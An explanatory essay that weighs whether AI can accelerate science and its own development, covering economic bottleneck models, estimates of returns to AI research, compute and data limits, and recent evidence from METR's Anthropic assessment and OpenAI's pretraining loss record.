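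Drug development costs suggest little improvement. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return on research was 7.0% in 2025, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, finds that efficiency has stabilised but the industry still faces difficulties.

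DNA sequencing probably contributed to the recovery by easing the bottleneck itself. Cheap sequencing lets researchers find patients whose disease comes from a single faulty gene and build a disease model with the same fault. Such models predict fairly well what will work in people. But this benefit came more than 30 years after the first genomes were sequenced, and it has been far smaller for common diseases, which usually have no single genetic cause.

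### The optimists' case

Amodei agrees that research has bottlenecks. He suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when everything else the task requires stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks slow experiments and human institutions will hold AI back at first, but that AI will increasingly find ways around them. He expects a tenfold speed-up in biology and medicine, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

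Amodei's argument starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He believes a shortage of talent limits these discoveries more than the need for experiments does, because the same few people often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and successful projects were often small ones that few people expected to work.

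This is plausible, but each piece of evidence has another explanation. A scientist who has made one major discovery attracts money and good students, which help with the next one. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity in hindsight, but in the 1990s it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, and somebody would have had to test many of them to find the useful one.

Amodei also replies to the objection that AI only speeds up data analysis. He has in mind a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments, inventing methods and running laboratory robots or telling people what to do. In Jones's terms, he expects AI to take over most human tasks, so the two disagree less than it seems. With θ at −1, Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over just over half of human tasks, or about 78% if laboratory equipment doesn't improve. However,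 if AI tells a person which experiment to run, running it is still a human task.

A field could also speed up by running more projects in parallel. Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects a field can run. If a thousand projects start together and each takes five years, the field gets nothing for five years and then a thousand results. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Each project still needs a few rounds of experiments, though, and those take time. This explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, although both would require research to go at least 100 times faster.

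Running projects in parallel is a good answer to Amdahl's law but a weaker answer to Jones's argument, because a thousand projects need a thousand times as many animals, instruments and patients as one project. A field with more money can get them, but that raises research input rather than productivity.

Treating research as a set of separate steps works least well when the choice of experiments improves, because better choices make the experiments more productive. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. If AI could identify the successful ones in advance, the same number of trials would yield ten times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, for finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, so a tenfold gain in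 any one raises overall productivity tenfold. But they also expect that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, and their formula doesn't include such a limit.

The gain from choosing drugs better is also limited. If one in ten drugs succeeds, perfect foresight could raise the success rate at most tenfold. Drug research lacks foresight about what works in patients. Scannell, relying mainly on technical assessments from 2021, expects AI to have a modest effect in the near term because the diseases that still need drugs have the worst data to learn from. AI has improved enormously since 2021, but a better system can't recover information that nobody has collected.

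Amodei thinks that better drugs would also make trials faster. Most trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes many patients to detect such a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 went through trials in nine months. But researchers testing a drug against ageing would still have to wait for people to age, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicted the outcome.

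In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could supply far more than the 600-fold growth in research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the collective research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. Even in their conservative scenario, where power shortages stop the largest training runs from growing further, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of human researchers, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress if research required only thinking.

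To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse then round the required growth up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten. The result, 10,000-fold, is still far less than the ten million-fold growth they expect. With so much spare capacity for thinking, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People could move from desk work to laboratory work, and robots could later do laboratory work too. AI researchers might also have abilities no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

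The tenfold allowance is the weak point because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments at a fixed rate. In Jones's model with θ at −1, extra thinking can't do this. If humans still do 60% of their present research tasks, the speed-up factor stays below about 6.3 whether the machines improve a thousandfold or ten million-fold. Growth in AI research effort matters only if AI also takes over most human tasks, as it would once robots could run the experiments.

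Institutions and companies can also remove slow steps directly. Blekhman lists many delays in biomedical research that have nothing to do with biology, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant and the further months for ethical approvals and contracts between universities. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours, using its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the six parts of its system. Capable's experience suggests that some delays that seem fixed can be greatly shortened, but that better AI alone doesn't shorten them.

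### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for millions of extremely capable AI systems that work many times faster than people. Jones replies that even such a country would not make research ten times as fast if θ is −1 and computers can do at most half of human research tasks. This conclusion depends on the value of θ.

The best evidence is a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated a formula like the one above for each of hundreds of fields of science and technology by comparing the results of teams with different members. In every field θ appeared to be negative, and in the median field it was about −1. In effect, a team's results depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

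The study varied the people in a team, not the abilities of machines. Jones mentions this difference but argues that the same principles apply. They may not apply well. Human colleagues differ by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred, while AI might do some tasks a million times faster than a person, and nobody knows whether θ stays the same over such a range. Also, good colleagues can't easily do a weak colleague's work if they lack that person's skills, but researchers may drop a slow task and reach the same goal another way. Even if θ is −1 over a few years, it could be closer to zero over a few decades, once people have reorganised their work around AI. Amodei makes essentially this argument when he distinguishes the short run from the long run.

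Another consideration that supports Jones is that a single mistake can ruin an entire project in many fields. If a design has 100 critical parts and AI gets each one right 98% of the time, all of them are right only 13% of the time. A score of 98% on an exam, where marks add up, is therefore weak evidence that AI could design a working rocket. This problem should shrink as AI becomes more reliable and learns to check its own work, so the argument applies less to future AI than to present AI.

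Experiments could settle some of this. Jones suggests dividing real research projects into small tasks, varying how well people or machines do each one, and measuring the effect on the final result. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI can replicate machine learning papers, already divides 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. An experiment like the one Jones suggests would estimate θ for machines directly, at least for work done on computers.

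### Bottlenecks across the economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so the slowest fields don't limit it. They think mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on theory or simulation could supply a century's worth of development in a decade, even with no progress in medicine or particle physics.

Jones disagrees because the economy combines technologies much as a project combines tasks. Suppose two equally important fields progress at the same pace, and then one becomes 100 times as fast. The ordinary average of their speeds rises to 50.5 times its original level, but the harmonic average, which gives more weight to the slower field, rises to just under 2 times. Similarly, a cure for every cancer would leave people to die of heart disease or dementia, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.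 A tenfold speed-up of the whole economy would therefore require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in most fields of research.

Computers are Jones's main example. He says calculations per dollar have grown by a factor of 10¹⁷ over the past 50 years, while total factor productivity has only tripled. Both figures look too high. A doubling every two years for 50 years gives a factor of about 30 million, and productivity growth of 1.25% a year gives 1.9. Even on these lower figures, calculations per dollar grew far more than productivity. As calculation got cheaper, people spent relatively little on it and much more on things that had barely changed, such as restaurant meals and education. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

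The right average depends on the question. For living standards, Jones has the better case, because people need many different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly interested in the dangers and decisions that new technology brings, and a leap in a single field could be enough to create a new weapon.

Agrawal and colleagues report similar results from the economist Charles Jones, who did not develop the model above. He estimates that infinite automation of all mental work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%, as Amdahl's law predicts when a third of the work becomes instant. In a more detailed model he developed with Christopher Tonetti, automation eventually speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher after 20 years and 19% higher after 40 than it would otherwise have been.

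Benjamin Jones points out that a speed-up far below tenfold would still change the world. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a factor of 1.44, living standards would rise about 50-fold over the next 150 years instead of about 15-fold. Because a one-off gain raises growth only temporarily, AI would have to keep improving, or keep taking over more tasks, for most of that time.

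## Can research speed itself up?

AI could keep improving for a long time if it did the research that improves it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design a better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument leaves out diminishing returns. A better AI system is a better researcher, but the next improvement is also harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty.

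### The loop

AI systems already do some AI research. This field of research improves software, which here means everything about an AI system except the hardware: its algorithms, its training data and the methods for training and using it. With better software, the same computers can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. These researchers then improve the software again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can put a better AI system to work almost at once, while better hardware takes years to manufacture and install.

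Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than present systems, and that OpenAI would use all its computing power for research.

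The workforce would also grow quickly. The number of American researchers took seventy years to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated workforce would grow as much within months or years, even if software efficiency improved no faster than it does now.

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without runaway acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff of what would happen if computers did all the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, because the computers now work twice as fast. The third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years in total. In practice, people did most of the research, and faster computers did not make them work faster. Each doubling also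 required more researchers, more money and new factories.

### When does the loop accelerate?

The idea production function from earlier gives an exact condition. With S for the level of software, it becomes

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β)

where λ again measures how much extra researchers help and β measures diminishing returns. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input I is proportional to S. If we set S to 1 at the moment of full automation and call the growth rate at that moment g, then

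growth rate of S = g × S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. r is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

On these terms, limited automation held back the chip loop more than poor returns did. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for chip density, which gives an r of 5 if λ is 1. Progress would therefore have accelerated if each doubling of density had also doubled research input. Research input didn't double, because faster chips sped up only some of the tasks in chip research. For the American economy, β is 3.1 and r is only about 0.3.

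The formula also shows how quickly progress would accelerate. When S grows at some rate G, G itself grows at a rate of (λ−β) × G. It follows that 1/G falls by λ−β every year, and the time to reach a speed-up factor of m is

time = (1 − 1/m) / (g × (λ−β))

Suppose software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, so that g is 1.85 a year, and that λ is 1 and β is 0.75. Then r is 1.33, and the loop passes the three thresholds as follows:

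| Speed-up factor | Time since full automation | Total improvement in software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 months | 10,000-fold |
| 40 | 25 months | 2.6 million-fold |
| 480 | 26 months | 53 billion-fold |

Progress takes almost two years to become ten times as fast, and then less than three months to become 480 times as fast. The formula gives an infinite rate soon afterwards, so it must stop being accurate before then.

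Now suppose that β is 1.25, so r is 0.8. The loop fades, but progress may start much faster, because replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers raises research input all at once. If this makes progress ten times as fast on the first day, it takes 23 months to slow to its old pace. In that time software improves 10,000-fold, as in the first case. That improvement would have taken five years at the old pace. The two cases therefore bring equal progress in the first two years and differ mainly in what happens next.

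### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates of r for AI come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It measures output by how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen, and uses the number of papers published in a field as a proxy for research input. Its central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

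*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates from several studies and adds one based mainly on the computing power needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
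| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover 90% of the probability, and the others cover 95%. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for training language models is entirely above 1.

That result depends on counting papers, which is a poor measure of research input. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which came from computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the work behind these models. Ho and Whitfill also estimate research input from OpenAI's computing spending and staff, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year, respectively, from 2022 to 2025. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software became three times as efficient each year. This gives an r of about 0.96, so the two estimates fall on opposite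 sides of the threshold.

Both methods use data from years when companies were also rapidly buying more computers. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, help large models much more than small ones. If the growth in hardware made part of the measured software progress possible, r would be lower with fixed hardware. Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and none fully accounts for the benefit of having more capable researchers rather than just more of them.

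Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and conclude that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

For the same numbers, the simple formula gives 15 months and their calculation gives 17, for two reasons. In their calculation, the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and each later one is 24% shorter, while in the formula progress also speeds up during the first doubling, which therefore takes only 3.9 months. They also count nine doublings, although eight and a half are enough.

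The value of λ matters more than this difference. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is still about right even if λ and β are not. But r alone determines only whether progress accelerates, and how soon it does also depends on λ. With r kept at 1.4, a tenfold speed-up takes 21 months if λ is 1 and three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

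All these estimates apply to a laboratory in which AI does everything. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when partial automation would make progress accelerate without more people or hardware. If r is about 1, each point gained on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities must raise the productivity of AI research by 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since companies adopted AI coding agents. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each doubling has raised effective research input by about half, less than the doubling required. They add that the 9% figure has been rising, so the loop may be getting closer to the threshold.

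### Duplicated effort

A million AI researchers may often have the same idea. The formula allows for this through λ, but economists have tested it mainly where research input grows by a few percent a year. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, the formula implies that progress would become 10,000 times as fast on the first day at a λ of 1, and 100 times as fast even at 0.5. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time.

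A company could also use better software to make its AI researchers think faster or make them more capable, though, rather than only adding copies, and a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. Chan and colleagues also suggest imagining the reverse, in which AI companies have only a tenth as many researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically, which suggests that the amount of research labour matters a lot today. This is a fair argument that the first few doublings of the workforce would help, but much weaker evidence that the ten-thousandth copy would.

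### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test new algorithms, which takes computing power. If hardware is fixed, the AI workforce can grow while the computing power available for experiments stays the same. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have shifted strongly towards computing, and they did. Computing per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages. A rise of more than 1% means that the two are good substitutes, so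 more AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

The answer reverses if experiments must grow with the largest models. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a model a thousand times its size. Whitfill and Wu therefore also count how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a company could afford. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew quickly. The estimate is then −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, r no longer matters, and progress could accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved.

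This evidence, from 27 yearly observations of four companies, is weak for either answer. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing for experiments, so they assumed that it was always a third of computing for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments nearly constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define an experiment differently.

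The evidence on which assumption is right is also mixed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and they might get better at this.

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which more labour always helps but can't fully replace computing power. With computing for experiments fixed, only the labour part of research input grows, and they estimate that part at about a third. Each r is therefore divided by three, so even the estimate for training language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the feedback loop weakens over time.

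Research can speed up a lot even with fixed computing power. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula like Jones's, but with a bottleneck strength of −0.2 instead of −1. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, which is between the thresholds of 10 and 40. With a strength of −1, it would only double the speed if labour and computing count equally.

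Davidson thinks bottlenecks of −0.2 are about as strong as is plausible. One reason, suggested by a reader, is that the ratio of labour to computing in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive but conceded that the argument is weaker if the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models. Companies have always been able to afford some of those, because they bought more computers as their models grew.

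They could also keep buying more hardware. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates about even odds that the software loop alone could sustain an acceleration. It puts the odds at 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for one in which AI helps produce more chips. These figures are judgements, and the hardware loops are slower because they depend on factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops with another in which a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. Growth can't actually become infinite, but the result shows how much the assumption of fixed hardware can matter.

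### Data

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful training examples for AI systems that are better than they are.

Companies already have a partial solution to the shortage of data. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research has the same advantage, because an AI researcher can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Feedback in biology is slower and less reliable. A shortage of data may therefore be more likely to limit which abilities the loop improves than to stop the loop.

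Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, which is all the loop needs, while its abilities in most of the economy improve more slowly. Research on AI could then speed up tenfold without a similar gain in medicine. Progress in the narrow abilities might eventually spread to the rest, but the formula for r doesn't show whether or when this would happen.

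### Tasks that resist automation

The derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. In Jones's model, a few tasks that only humans can do limit the speed-up, however good the machines are. But that limit rises if machines keep taking over tasks, and Tadepalli works out how fast they have to do so.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but progress still accelerates if efficiency and capability both improve quickly enough. Efficiency is the amount of research a given amount of computing power can do on automated tasks, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Both must improve because the tasks left to humans limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

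Tadepalli measures capability using METR's estimates of AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI succeeds at half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimates how much work consists of tasks of each length and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do.

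The returns have to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate assumes somewhat weaker bottlenecks than Jones's main case, but it stays above 1 under other assumptions. The same data give 2.7 with a bottleneck strength of −1, and about 1.35 even if only the slowest task matters. Progress can therefore accelerate while the set of human tasks shrinks, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find.

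The capability estimate is further above the threshold than the other, but it is less reliable. It is based on 96 tasks, mostly in software, and assumes that only length makes a task difficult. Some short tasks may remain hard to automate for years, such as deciding which of several surprising results to investigate further. If a fixed set of such tasks remained for humans, the human share would stop shrinking and Jones's limit would apply again.

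When Tadepalli varies all the assumptions within plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI becomes more efficient, which only AI companies can measure well.

### Long training runs

A new model can take three months or more to train. If AI researchers had to wait for each new model before they could work any faster, the loop could repeat only about four times a year.

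AI companies may not have to wait for a long training run to get a better model. They often improve a model after its main training run, with further training or better tools. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could also make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. If software became 10,000 times as efficient, a three-month run would take about 13 minutes. But that run would only produce a model as capable as the old one. To get a more capable model, a company has to use some of the efficiency gain for more training, so training time would fall by less.

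### When would the acceleration stop?

Ord points out that the formula for r treats improvement as continuous, but each trip around the loop takes some time, called the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, software can't become infinitely good by a fixed date, however much it improves on each trip. Progress could still accelerate. For example, software could improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that.

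A minimum generation time makes the higher thresholds much harder to reach. Suppose each generation takes at least a month, and software efficiency used to double every 4.5 months. Progressing 10 times as fast would then require each generation to make software 4.7 times as efficient. Progressing 40 times as fast would require a gain of about 470-fold per generation, and 480 times as fast would require about 10³²-fold.

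Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI takes over research and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady rate, then slow as software approaches a ceiling. That ceiling might come from the training data, from neural networks as a method or from the hardware, and it could be far below the most intelligent system that physics allows.

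Acceleration could also end sooner because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when the steps AI doesn't improve become the bottleneck. Some steps also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Two members of the team wrote in a July 2026 METR note that the evidence for any one of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

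Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its effective limits. That is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress from software and hardware together. In the earlier example with an r of 1.33, progress becomes 40 times as fast after software has improved by about 6.4 orders of magnitude, so it might briefly reach that speed. But a career's worth of progress, or 40 years at the recent pace, would require about 40 orders of magnitude. On these estimates, software would reach its limits long before AI made that much progress in a year, unless researchers found a new kind of AI that improved without such large gains in efficiency.

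## Is AI research already accelerating?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the companies that build it should see the effect first. Most of the relevant data are secret, but in November 2026 Anthropic let METR publish an assessment based on internal data, and OpenAI released a record of its training results since 2022. Both show a break in the trend, but the breaks differ greatly in size.

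### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

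The main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

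The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data, and other reasonable choices give speed-up factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR suggests the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement is a factor of about 2 on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the factor. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks less useful for measuring how fast the models are improving.

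METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the increase in pace, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else about 0.2, so the speed-up factor without AI would have been about 1.2.

AI seems to contribute mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But in the interviews, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

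Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence therefore supports the rise in the index much better than it supports the claim that AI caused 80% of that rise.

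*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

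The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says more cautiously that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it.

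### A jump, a faster trend or a late arrival?

The break might be mostly a one-time jump in scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by the released models alone, scores could have jumped once, with Anthropic's large Mythos model, and otherwise risen at their old pace. That is hard to reconcile with the unreleased models in METR's data, whose scores keep climbing quickly after the jump. But the forum user who redrew the graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data about as well as METR's single change of slope. The lasting speed-up would then be 1.63 rather than 1.9.

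Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to a speed-up that OpenAI had already had. Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster then, but did by a similar amount in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic's doubling might therefore come from large-scale training in reasoning, which OpenAI had done first.

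This explanation fits METR's findings that the factor was lower, at 1.4, across all developers and that other causes played a role in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the redacted evidence, attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. The two accounts could both be partly true if better reasoning training started the acceleration and the resulting models then helped sustain it.

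Benchmark scores also tend to improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that companies focus on in training. Epoch AI examined four capability measures and found acceleration in all but one, which was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions. The speed-up may therefore be real for the tasks that companies train on but considerably smaller elsewhere.

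### OpenAI's training record

OpenAI's data concern pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that progress at this stage is the key to understanding advances in AI. The usual measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

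loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would always give that token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. No model can achieve that, because text is partly unpredictable.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with about 0.76, started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, these losses mean that the three models typically gave the correct next token a chance of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

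In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in the record. OpenAI had tested all the models on text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast.

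This is more impressive than it may look, because a given fall in loss gets harder to achieve as a model improves. Researchers usually describe this with a scaling law:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−α)

The floor comes from the unpredictable part of the text, and α is a small positive number. If effective compute grows by the same percentage every year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss would normally fall by less each year. If the same law still holds, effective compute must have grown more than seven times as fast as before for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

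Even so, 7.1 is not the speed-up factor for AI research, because pretraining is only one part of building a model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later and it was far more capable. The old pace on this measure was therefore very slow while OpenAI's models were improving quickly, so any return to a normal pace would look like an enormous acceleration.

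The speed-up factor is much smaller when measured from a different starting point. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year after the first GPT-3.5 models. The loss fell by 0.08 between them, more than half the present yearly pace, so the speed-up relative to that year is a factor of about 2. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that much of the factor of 7.1 comes from the slow years in between.

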